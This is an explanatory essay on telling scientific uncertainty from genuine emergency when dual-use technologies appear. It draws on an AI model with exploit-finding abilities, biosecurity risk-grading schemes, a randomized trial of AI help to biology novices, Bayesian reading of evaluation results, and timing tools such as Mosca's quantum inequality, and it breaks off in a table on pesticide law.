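# Telling uncertainty from emergency when a new dual-use technology appears

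## What uncertainty, risk and emergency mean in these decisions

A dual-use technology is a technology or piece of knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Nuclear physics is the classic example, and software that finds security flaws is a recent one. Governments and companies often have to decide how to treat a new dual-use technology before anyone knows how much harm it makes possible. Sometimes they have time to study it first, but in an emergency the harm would occur before the study was finished. The two situations are easy to confuse because both tend to begin with an alarming report and little evidence.

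US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had to make a decision of this kind in April 2026. The AI company Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April Bessent and Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at short notice to make sure the banks knew of the danger and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent was worried, among other things, that a payment system outage could leave banks unable to send money, Mueller reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (2026). Yet none of the examples Anthropic had published specifically involved a financial institution. The nearest was a browser flaw that let a hacker's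 website read data from another site, such as a victim's bank. Bessent and Powell could have asked for tests and said nothing until the results came, or gone to the public at once, but they chose to warn the banks privately that same week.

Anthropic had described a capability, meaning something that a technology lets people do, whether or not anyone has done it yet. A bank's security team can use this one to find and repair flaws in the bank's software, and a thief can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos first to a small group of technology and finance firms, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became available.

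To judge how much worse a frightening new capability has made things, an official needs to know its uplift, which is the harm a person could do with the tool beyond what they could already do without it. Skilled intruders were breaking into browsers long before 2026. A model that can only do the same adds little to their abilities, but it may add a great deal to those of a novice who could do none of it before.

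### Known odds and unknown odds

The next question is how likely an attack is. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the standard account of why such a question sometimes has no good answer. He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not.

People can learn the odds by calculating them, as with a fair die, or by counting past cases, as with fires. Nobody can tell whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers thousands of buildings can tell roughly how many will, and can charge for the loss in advance. Knight borrowed another example from the champagne trade, where producers know what proportion of bottles will burst and treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like wages. The size of the proportion hardly matters, so long as it is steady. Uncertainty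 begins where nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique". There was no such group for the first model able to break into most of the world's software.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that only dice, coins and other textbook devices come with exact probabilities, so almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. People who treat a real decision as one of risk, with known odds, are choosing to simplify it. The difference between risk and uncertainty is therefore one of degree, and it can depend on how much time is available. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* gives a new type of virus as a case without data, and adds that an agency may lack the time or resources to work out odds that it could in principle learn.

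Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty mattered less to someone facing a single decision than to an insurer. A man who must bet on the color of a ball from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black ones, has to turn his opinion into a probability and act as though the chances were even. He cannot pool his bet with thousands of others, as an insurer can. Most people still get some of the benefit of pooling, because their gains and losses partly cancel out over a lifetime. But Knight made an exception for decisions that put a whole fortune or a life at stake, and the worst dual-use decisions are of that kind.

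"Risk" also has a technical meaning that can mislead here. In many fields it means expected loss, such as the statistically expected number of deaths from an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk traces this usage to an American reactor safety study of 1975. An expert who calls a risk "small" in this sense has already used a probability to calculate it, and an official is entitled to ask where that probability came from.

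### What makes a situation an emergency

*Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2009) defines an emergency as a situation in which there is a risk of significant harm and someone must act urgently to avert or reduce it. Both conditions must hold, so a grave harm that people can still prevent next year is not an emergency today, and neither is a trivial loss that will happen tonight. The definition does not require anyone to know how likely the harm is.

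Philosophers have found the second condition, urgency, harder to define than the first. On the simplest reading, a matter is urgent when little time remains before action becomes useless. Porter (2024), in *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, objects that a deadline alone gives nobody a reason to act. For example, a sales offer may really end at midnight, but that gives customers no reason to buy goods they have no use for.

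Porter finds another reading in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which urgency depends on how important a need is. This reading leaves out time, so it cannot explain why Hamlet is at fault in Porter's retelling of the play. Hamlet ought to overthrow an ineffective king because a Norwegian army is invading. He eventually does, but he broods for so long that many more lives are lost in repelling the invasion. His action was right and his reasons were important, but he still deserves blame for the delay. Moen and Sterri (2021), in *The Ethics of Emergencies*, offer a third account, in which the norms of emergency work like informal insurance. People accept a duty to rescue others from sudden large misfortunes, and can count on rescue in return. Porter answers that a dream job advertised for only a few days is also urgent, even though nobody needs rescuing.

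In Porter's own view, urgency governs how people deliberate. Urgent considerations are those that "foreclose or prohibit further deliberation". In Porter's example, a patient has progressive nerve damage, and a doctor thinks that a certain drug would stop it. A test to confirm this takes a day, and the drug takes four to ten days to work, so if the doctor tests first, protection begins between day five and day eleven. Each day makes more of the damage permanent, and the drug's side effects are milder than serious nerve damage. At some point, ordering the test becomes the wrong decision, even though it would improve the doctor's knowledge.

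The deadline reading is the more useful of these for an official, who can try to estimate how much time is left. But Porter's account helps explain why a mistake about urgency is so harmful. Someone who judges a matter urgent stops asking questions, and so loses the best chance of finding out that it was not. Porter also distinguishes urgency from the *sense* of urgency, a feeling that may match the facts well or badly. In the week of the bank meeting, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that there was "definitely a sense of urgency", as Bloomberg reported. Taken literally, that describes the mood in Washington. Whether the matter was urgent depended on how soon attackers would get hold of Mythos or something like it.

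It helps to treat "this is an emergency" as a claim. Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, urges scholars to study emergencies as claims that particular people make to a particular audience, which accepts, ignores or rejects them. Rubenstein cites US Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003 about Iraq's weapons. Others could check parts of Powell's claim, and after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles. We can break any such claim into parts by asking what the harm would be, how the new capability would cause it and when it would be too late to prevent it.

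It also matters who is making the claim and what they have seen. In April 2026 the company that had built the model was the first to make the claim. A firm that warns of its product's dangers also advertises the product's power. That is a reason to check the warning, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. The Federal Reserve was badly placed to check. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), it had no access to the model for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions had begun to patch their systems.

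Audiences can be wrong to reject a claim of emergency as well as to accept one. Rubenstein warns that emergency politics often works against people whose troubles are chronic, because long-running harm seldom looks like news. Whether climate change is an emergency is disputed. Mittiga (2025) argues, against two other political theorists, that there are compelling reasons to count it as one.

### Two separate questions

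Whether anyone knows the odds and whether action can wait are independent of each other, and real cases fill all four combinations.

| | Urgent: waiting gives up protection | Not urgent: waiting gives up little |
|---|---|---|
| Known: experience gives usable odds | Flooded New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Building fires, as an insurer sees them |
| Uncertain: no record to go by | Mythos and the banks, April 2026 | Whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, before the first test |

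Once the levees in New Orleans had failed, people in flooded houses were obviously in urgent danger. Before the storm, the same danger had been known for years but was not urgent. Tanguay-Renaud mentions neglected levee maintenance and inadequate planning, work that the authorities could have done on an ordinary timetable. Cases can change category over time, and neglected routine work is one cause. The category also depends on who is assessing the case. A burning house is an emergency for the fire brigade but one entry in a table of losses for the insurer.

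The atomic bomb is the most instructive of the four cases, because the possible harm was as large as a harm can be. Sandin (2008) recounts in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* that the scientists who built the bomb seriously considered whether it might start a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere. They had no earlier explosions from which to estimate the probability. But the danger could begin only when they set off a bomb, so they were free to finish their calculations first, and the calculations ruled it out. Sandin asks what would have happened had they been wrong. That is a fair worry about the quality of the study, and it would have been a reason to do more calculations before the test.

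With Mythos, nobody had that control. Anthropic could hold back its own model, but not the similar ones that others were expected to build. How long the banks had was also uncertain, and estimating that is a separate task.

### Two errors, and two principles that answer them

People who merge the two questions make one of two mistakes. The first is to treat every unknown as an emergency. They reason that because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, everyone must act now. That conclusion follows only if waiting would lose something. By the same reasoning, the atmosphere question would have required an emergency response on the day someone first raised it, when physicists needed time to do the calculations.

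Others treat every unknown as a reason to wait for more evidence, which assumes that the evidence will arrive before the harm does. Porter's doctor would make this mistake by insisting on certainty while the patient lost the use of their legs. Porter adds that such a doctor may be protecting their own feelings and reputation rather than the patient. Officials face the same temptation, because whoever commissions a study can cite it in their defence whatever happens. Both errors have a long history of causing harm.

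The precautionary principle is meant to prevent the second error. Under it, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. An often-quoted version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives as an example. Munthe's *Precautionary Principle* (2020) describes an early stage of "skepticism and scorn", when critics found the principle unclear and impractical. The critics have a point about the bare statement, because it removes one excuse for delay but leaves open what anyone should do, or how drastically. If it is read as an order to act at once against every harm that someone can imagine, it leads back to the first error.

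A second idea, proportionality, must set the limit. A response is proportionate if its cost and severity fit the harm it can be expected to prevent, and if no equally effective alternative is less harsh. The idea is old in the ethics of war. Sandin gives the example of bombing a whole area to drive out a few insignificant guerrillas, where the aim may be legitimate but the means are far out of proportion to it.

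Some legislatures grant different powers for different kinds of emergency. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, as Tanguay-Renaud describes it, allows only a limited list of closely tailored measures in a pandemic or after an industrial accident. In a war, it lets the government make any orders it reasonably believes necessary. Both situations count as emergencies, so calling something an emergency does not by itself justify any particular power.

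By this standard, the bank meeting needed little evidence to justify it, because it took up only some executives' time and pushed banks towards repairs worth making even if no attack came. An order to suspend online banking until engineers had checked every system would certainly have caused major disruption for millions of customers, so it would have needed a much better-supported estimate of the danger than anyone had that week.

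## Finding out what the new capability can do

Anthropic had announced a capability, but the banks needed an estimate of harm. To produce one, an analyst has to find out whether the capability works outside a demonstration, who could use it, what else an attack would require, how much of the attack the same attacker could already carry out, and how well existing defences would hold. A reassuring answer to any one of these questions can mean that an alarming capability would do little harm. A capability that looks modest can also matter a great deal if it supplies the one step at which attackers have always failed.

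### Demonstrations and working tools

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts the evidence about misuse of AI into three stages, following a framework by Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry. Researchers first check whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, then test how well it does it, and then use real-world reports to see whether anyone uses it that way. One success in a hundred attempts proves that something is possible, but it is little help to a criminal who needs the method to work right away against a particular target. Evidence of real use is the most convincing, but it comes after the harm has begun.

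Loose language makes early evidence harder to interpret and can change how people make decisions. In a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), edited by Paxton, the ethicist Alex John London distinguishes two meanings of "emergent abilities", a phrase AI researchers had used for skills that appeared in language models as the models grew. It may mean only that nobody predicted how well a model would do on some task, or it may mean that the model has acquired a new inner capacity, such as planning or reasoning about causes. If models are just getting better at known tasks, the possible attacks stay the same and only their odds change. But models that are gaining new capacities may do things nobody has thought of, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense. London expects some decision-makers to respond to that uncertainty by guarding against the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

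Experiments can separate the two meanings. London describes studies in which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave language models planning problems, then renamed the objects in each problem without changing its structure. The models' performance fell to almost nothing, which suggested that they had been matching familiar wording. Those models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. The method is still useful, because an ability that disappears when the names change will also be of no use to an attacker whose target differs from the demonstration. London wants researchers to run such tests before anyone publicizes a capability, and he worries when the company that sells a system also produces the research on what it can do.

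### The rest of the attack

A working capability is rarely all that an attack requires. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited biologists and chemists from universities and had a lot of money to spend on weapons. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker, 2010) recounts how persistent technical problems defeated most of its plans. Its biological attacks injured nobody, and it never made the large stock of nerve agent it wanted, but it made enough for two attacks that killed 19 people and injured hundreds. An analyst who judged the cult by its money and staff would have overestimated it, but dismissing it because of its failures would have been a worse mistake.

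Aum's scientists could read the published literature. Specialists in biological weapons distinguish such explicit knowledge, which people can write down and follow like a recipe, from tacit knowledge, the skill that laboratory workers gain from experience. The distinction affects who could use a new tool. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, the 2012 book that grew out of Tucker's project, concluded that the technologies it covers would be far beyond a terrorist group's abilities without help from a state or a company. A determined state might succeed over time. Sprinkle also notes that Tucker accepted that the importance of tacit knowledge was open to debate.

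How much danger a new capability adds depends on what attackers could already do. *Selected Prior Analyses Used to Inform the Framework*, from the National Academies, summarizes an analysis that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific built around this comparison. Its analysts first considered whether someone could use synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, to obtain a given dangerous agent at all. If so, they then considered whether this gave an attacker any advantage over other routes, such as theft. A new route that is harder than the old one adds little danger unless the old route is closed to the attacker, for instance because guards protect the only existing stocks.

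The uplift from a tool, counted in extra successful attacks, is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the difference between the chance of success with the tool and without it. If a tool raises a novice's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the chance triples, but a thousand attempts produce only two more successes. If the same tool raises a trained person's chance from 20% to 30%, the chance rises by only half, but a thousand attempts produce a hundred more successes. There are usually far more novices than experts, so an estimate needs the number of attempts as well as the change in the chance of success. It also has to allow for extra attempts by people who try because the tool makes an attack look feasible.

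### Two schemes for grading the danger

Two published schemes put these considerations into a fixed order. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, drew up one of them for the Department of Defense. That scheme, in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), has four factors, each with several elements.

| Factor | Elements | Concern is higher when |
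|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | Ease of use; rate of development; barriers to use; synergy with other technologies | The tools are easy to use, or improving fast, and few technical obstacles remain |
| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery; scope of casualties; predictability of results | An attack could hurt many people, and the attacker could rely on the result without much testing |
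| Requirements of actors | Access to expertise; access to resources; organizational footprint | A small group with modest skills and means could manage it |
| Potential for mitigation | Deterrence and prevention; recognizing an attack; attribution; managing the consequences | Defenders would struggle to prevent, notice, trace or contain an attack |

Barriers deserve particular attention because a single bottleneck can hold back an entire line of attack, and removing it can quickly increase the danger. An official who knows where the bottleneck is can tell which research news to worry about. Footprint matters because a large operation is hard to hide. Defences can also reduce the danger before anyone uses them. The committee expects the US stockpile of smallpox vaccine, for example, to deter attackers because an attack would achieve less. The National Academies add questions to help assessors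 apply the factors, such as whether an attack might create panic and how long its effects might last.

The committee did not score or weight the factors because they overlap too much to add up. Its members discussed each capability under all four headings and then ranked the capabilities against one another. They were most concerned about re-creating known disease-causing viruses and making existing bacteria more dangerous, since the technology for both was already usable. They also put the use of microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the human body in the top group, because its novelty would strain defences.

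An official can use a ranking of this kind to decide what to look at first, but it does not show that even the top item is dangerous enough to justify action. The committee also left out benefits, as well as the intentions and real abilities of possible attackers, which would probably have required classified information. According to IAP, a global network of science academies, there are many methods for assessing the risks of new science but nothing comparable for assessing its benefits in relation to the Biological Weapons Convention. Officials who rely on the available tools will therefore tend to understand the risks in much more detail than the benefits.

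The four headings also fit capabilities outside biology. In the Mythos case, the requirements of actors depended largely on who could get hold of the model, and the potential for mitigation depended largely on how fast the banks could fix their software.

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, devised the other scheme. He set it out in his 2010 report and gave it its final form in the 2012 book. It has four criteria:

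- ease of misuse, including how much explicit and tacit knowledge misuse would take
- accessibility, meaning whether people can buy or otherwise obtain the technology, and at what price
- magnitude of the potential harm, counting deaths, injuries, economic costs and social disruption
- imminence of potential misuse, from near-term to long-term

Tucker scored each criterion high, medium or low and averaged the four. Two of his examples fall at opposite ends of the scale.

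| | Chemical micro process devices (miniature equipment for making chemicals) | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of misuse | Medium | Low |
| Accessibility | High | Medium |
| Magnitude of harm | High | Low |
| Imminence | High | Low |
| Overall | High | Low |

To rate medium or high overall, a technology generally has to offer significant uplift, meaning an advantage over established ways of causing harm. If a technology had a low rating and no near prospect of misuse, Tucker advised putting it on a watch list and checking on it, so that governments could still bring in controls later.

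Tucker's most useful addition for anyone trying to recognize an emergency is imminence, or how soon a technology could be misused. The National Academies' scheme includes how fast a technology is developing, but Tucker made imminence a separate criterion. His scale is coarse, and an official can't tell from a rating of "near-term" whether there are weeks left or years.

Tucker also rated how well each technology would respond to control. Controls work best on a technology that consists of hardware, draws on few scientific disciplines, advances slowly and has spread to few countries. The best time to introduce them is around the prototype or early commercial stage, when it is possible to judge the risk and there is still time to act. He gave priority to technologies that scored at least medium on both danger and controllability.

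The scheme's weak point is that it averages the scores. A technology that scored high on everything except ease of misuse would come out halfway between medium and high, even if hardly anyone could misuse it. When an attack needs every condition at once, multiplying is more accurate, because one factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. National security analysts often multiply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses their familiar formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. However, multiplying three rough guesses produces a number that looks exact when it isn't.

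Michael Moodie, reviewing the 2012 book for the Arms Control Association in *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, also noted that the scores are subjective. He wondered whether another equally expert group would have given the same ones. The two versions of Tucker's project suggest that the worry is fair. In 2010, viral genome synthesis and micro process devices both scored high on danger and controllability. In 2012, by Moodie's account, only micro process devices scored high on both.

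Moodie also objected that Tucker simply assumed that some people would want to do harm. Tucker did so because guesses about motives, especially those of terrorists, lack evidence. Moodie pointed to a historical chapter in the same book about an insecticide that became a nerve agent only because a network of officials and companies worked to make it one. That is a good argument for studying intent when the actors are known, but Tucker's assumption is safer when a tool is about to reach millions of strangers.

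### A trial with 153 novices

Frameworks help people organize their judgments but don't supply the facts. Researchers can test whether a chatbot can stand in for tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest and longest randomized trial of this question in a physical laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone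 on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

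The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices. If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished instead of four. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

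Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned that analysis only afterwards, because so few people had completed the tasks, and it therefore deserves less weight than the main comparison. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

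Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or join the separate tasks into one project, so a real novice would face more obstacles than they did. But a real attacker might have years of training, or software built around the model to guide the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and by the end of 2026 AI companies had released several stronger generations. The trial remains the best measurement of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but it cannot show that later models are safe.

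### How far one result should move an opinion

Officials rarely have a trial this large and usually have to rely on a quicker test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how much the result of such a test should change their minds.

Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Evaluators have a test that raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. If they ran it on a thousand models that the official thought equally likely to be dangerous, the results would look like this.

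| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Of the 450 models that set off the alarm, 90 are dangerous, so an alarm should raise the official's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 20%. Of the 550 that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a clean result should lower it to about 2%. Many people told that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and has just gone off would put the chance far above 20%, because they would forget that 360 harmless models set it off too.

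In this example the clean result is more informative than the alarm, because it divides the official's belief by more than five, while the alarm only doubles it. Evaluators who want their alarms to be more informative should reduce false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 40% to 5% would mean that an alarm raised the same official's belief to 67%. A second test can also help. Even at the original 40% rate, another alarm from an equally good and independent test would raise the official's belief from 20% to 36%. But two tests that share a flaw will often be wrong together, so the second alarm may add almost nothing.

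The 90% is the least certain number in the example. Nobody has a set of truly dangerous models to check a test on, so evaluators have to estimate how many it would catch. Their estimate may well be too high, because a test can show only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company's own evaluations are a lower bound because more prompting, further training or different tools could reveal more.

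### When nobody can rule the danger out

In 2025 two AI companies took precautions because of this doubt, without having established that their models were dangerous. Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. The company had concluded that its previous model did not need this higher level of protection, known as ASL-3, but it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 did. It activated the protections anyway. Its policy requires them unless Anthropic has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a danger threshold. The measures included filters against a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

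OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability, which it defines as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The trial with novices in Boston was under way that summer, and its results seven months later showed no sign of the large effect that the companies feared. Those results do not show that the precautions were a mistake, because the companies had to decide before the evidence existed and the trial did not rule out a smaller effect.

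In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the verdict on Mythos but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. In the worked example, this would mean doubting that the test catches 90% of dangerous models. A test designed around the abilities of past models may track gradual progress well but miss a jump. If it caught only half of the dangerous models and gave as many false alarms as before, a clean result would lower the official's belief only from 10% to about 8.5%.

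The rule behind the 2025 decisions was to protect against a danger that nobody could rule out. It guards against the common error of treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety. It also gives developers a reason to test properly, because they bear the consequences of not knowing.

However, nobody can satisfy the rule if it is taken literally. A clean result in the worked example leaves a 2% chance of danger, and a second, independent one would leave about 0.3%. No number of clean results brings the chance to zero, so anyone who insists on certainty can always demand another test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because easy tests can no longer show that they are safe. A model that fails at simple laboratory questions is plainly no threat, but one that answers them all correctly might or might not be. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had this problem with a different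 threshold. The company reported in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* updates that confidently ruling out that threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under a strict "cannot rule it out" rule, the growing difficulty of testing would be enough to trigger protections, whether or not the danger had grown.

Like the precautionary principle, the rule does not specify how drastic a response should be. Anthropic's use of it was easy to defend because the measures caused little disruption and were reversible. They required a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen or remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

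A more workable rule would replace "ruled out" with "unlikely enough", where the acceptable probability depends on the burden the measure would impose and the harm it could prevent. People also need to agree in advance on which results would count as evidence for and against the danger. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that policymakers ask what evidence would support or challenge the risk behind any proposal. If advocates of a restriction cannot name a result that would change their minds, more testing will not settle the matter, and officials should not present the restriction as lasting only until the results come in.

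## Working out how much time there is

An official who has a fair estimate of what a new capability can do must next find out whether there is time to learn more before acting. This depends on the time to harm and the response time. The time to harm is how long people have left before they can no longer prevent the harm. The response time is how long a protective measure takes from the decision to its full effect. A danger two years away is urgent if the only remedy takes two years to put in place, but an official can spend another week studying a danger two weeks away if the remedy takes a day.

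Public debate about a new technology mostly concerns when the danger will arrive, although the time needed to respond is usually easier to estimate. In April 2026, nobody could say when attackers would have a model like Mythos, but each bank could measure how long it took to test and install a software patch.

### A formula for emergency

Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, proposed a formula that combines both times with the size of the risk:

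E = p × D × τ / T

Here p is the probability of the harm and D is the damage it would do. Risk, as insurers define it, is p times D. The reaction time is τ (tau), and the time left to intervene is T. Urgency is τ divided by T. On this account, a situation is an emergency if both risk and urgency are high.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, so the risk is 100 expected deaths. The only available measure takes six months.

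| Time left | Urgency (τ / T) | Emergency score | What the measure can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | 25 | Prevent the disaster, if work starts within 18 months |
| 6 months | 1 | 100 | Prevent the disaster, if work starts today |
| 3 months | 2 | 200 | Nothing, because it arrives three months late |

As the time left falls from two years to six months, the score rises, and so does the need to start work. At three months the score is twice what it was at six, but the measure is now useless because it would arrive too late. The score therefore reflects how bad the situation is, and an official who used it to decide where to spend money could pay for measures that no longer help.

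Each reaction time applies to one measure, and there may be several measures against the same danger. Lenton and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that "we have lost control" if the ratio is above 1. A bank that needs six months to replace a vulnerable program may need only a day to disconnect it from the internet. With three months left, the ratio is 2 for the replacement and about 0.01 for the disconnection. When the planned measure can't be finished in time, people need to find a faster one. If there is none, they can still limit the damage, as a bank does when it keeps copies of its records offline and practises restoring them.

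Lenton and colleagues make a similar allowance for climate change. They argue that there may be almost no time left to prevent some tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes hard to stop. Reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. The world may already be committed to about 10 metres of sea-level rise, but they estimate that the rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming and less than 1,000 years above 2°C. People may still be able to slow the melting even if it is too late to prevent it.

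The ratio of response time to time to harm also doesn't show how much time is left over. It is one half both for a measure that takes one day against a harm two days away and for a measure that takes ten years against a harm twenty years away, but the first leaves a day to think and the second leaves ten years. Subtracting the response time from the time to harm is more useful to someone deciding whether to commission a study, because it gives the latest date for starting work on the measure.

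Another difficulty is that the formula needs a probability. Lenton and colleagues do not calculate a score for the climate. They acknowledge that some scientists consider a global tipping point highly speculative, but reply that the damage would be so large and irreversible that it has to be taken into account, however limited the understanding. That may be right, but it is an argument for caution under uncertainty, and the formula adds nothing to it. The formula is more useful as a list of four things to find out than as a way to measure them.

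### Secrets that have to last

Sometimes the time to prevent harm runs out long before the dangerous capability exists. The standard example is quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) warned that large quantum computers would break the public-key cryptography now in use, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over the internet.

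An intelligence service does not have to wait for such a machine before it starts work. It can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them when it has a way to break the code. Replacing the code later does nothing for messages that someone has already copied. Mosca's inequality takes this into account. An organization is already late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to move to a new code, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old one.

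Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years after they are sent, changing its systems takes 5 years, and the code it uses now will be broken in 12 years. Any record sent under that code after year 2 will become readable too soon. If the hospital starts today, it will still be using the old code until year 5, so three years of records will be exposed, and each year of delay will expose another year's worth. To protect everything, it should have started three years ago, so it needs to act now even though the break is 12 years away. Subtracting only the 5 years of work from the 12 would wrongly suggest that it could wait seven years.

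For messages that need to stay secret for only one year, adding the five years the move takes gives six, which leaves the hospital six years to spare. Mosca therefore advises that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time should move sooner. If the hospital could move its most sensitive records in two years instead of five, it would be just in time to protect them all.

The move to new cryptography is slow. A company can patch a bug or remove a corrupt employee once it discovers them, but as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains, other systems rest on cryptography, and a replacement generally takes years to develop. The date of the break is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that an adversary might make the decisive advance and keep it secret until it was too late for everyone else. The same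 calculation applies if new mathematics breaks the code first, a possibility that became more pressing after the December 2026 warnings about encryption.

### When nobody knows the deadline

In the hospital example, the break came in year 12. Real forecasts are spread over many years, and an official has to take that range into account.

Suppose a protective measure takes nine months to put in place. Advisers think there is a 20% chance that harm will have become possible by month 9 and a 30% chance by month 12. If the official starts the measure today, there is a 20% chance that harm will become possible before the protection is in place. If the official first commissions a three-month study, the protection will not be in place until month 12, which raises that chance by 10 percentage points, to 30%. The chance of actual harm is lower, because it also depends on whether anyone uses the capability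 to attack.

An official who had asked only for a best guess would have missed this. A single date leaves out the chance that the danger arrives early, and a three-month study is risky because of that chance. The same advisers might say that the danger will most likely arrive in about two years. A nine-month measure would then seem to leave 15 months to spare, and the study would seem to carry no risk.

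How much risk a delay adds also depends on how fast the probability of the danger is rising. If it were 20% by month 9 and 21% by month 12, the same study would add only one percentage point. So it is better to ask advisers how likely the danger is to arrive before the measure takes effect, with and without a study, than to ask when it will arrive. Whether a study justifies 10 points of added risk depends on what it might reveal and on how probable the danger has to be before acting is worthwhile.

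A quick decision would still leave the 20% risk, because a measure that takes nine months to put in place can't protect anyone in month 4. Only a faster measure can reduce that risk. If a temporary measure took one month to put in place, and the chance of danger by then were 2%, the official could cut the risk to 2% and carry out the study while that measure was in place. The temporary measure would have to work against the same danger, and many only partly do.

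### Pesticide law and the length of a hearing

Some institutions must repeatedly judge whether action on a danger can wait, and have written tests for deciding. One of the most precise is in US pesticide law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can take a pesticide off the market at three speeds, and the evidence of urgency it needs depends on how long the slower procedures would take. An EPA order in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the rules.

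| Procedure | Time it takes | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | At least 18 months, if the case goes to a hearing | The risks of the pesticide outweigh its benefits |
| Suspension | Three or four months, for a hearing | Serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two that cancellation takes |
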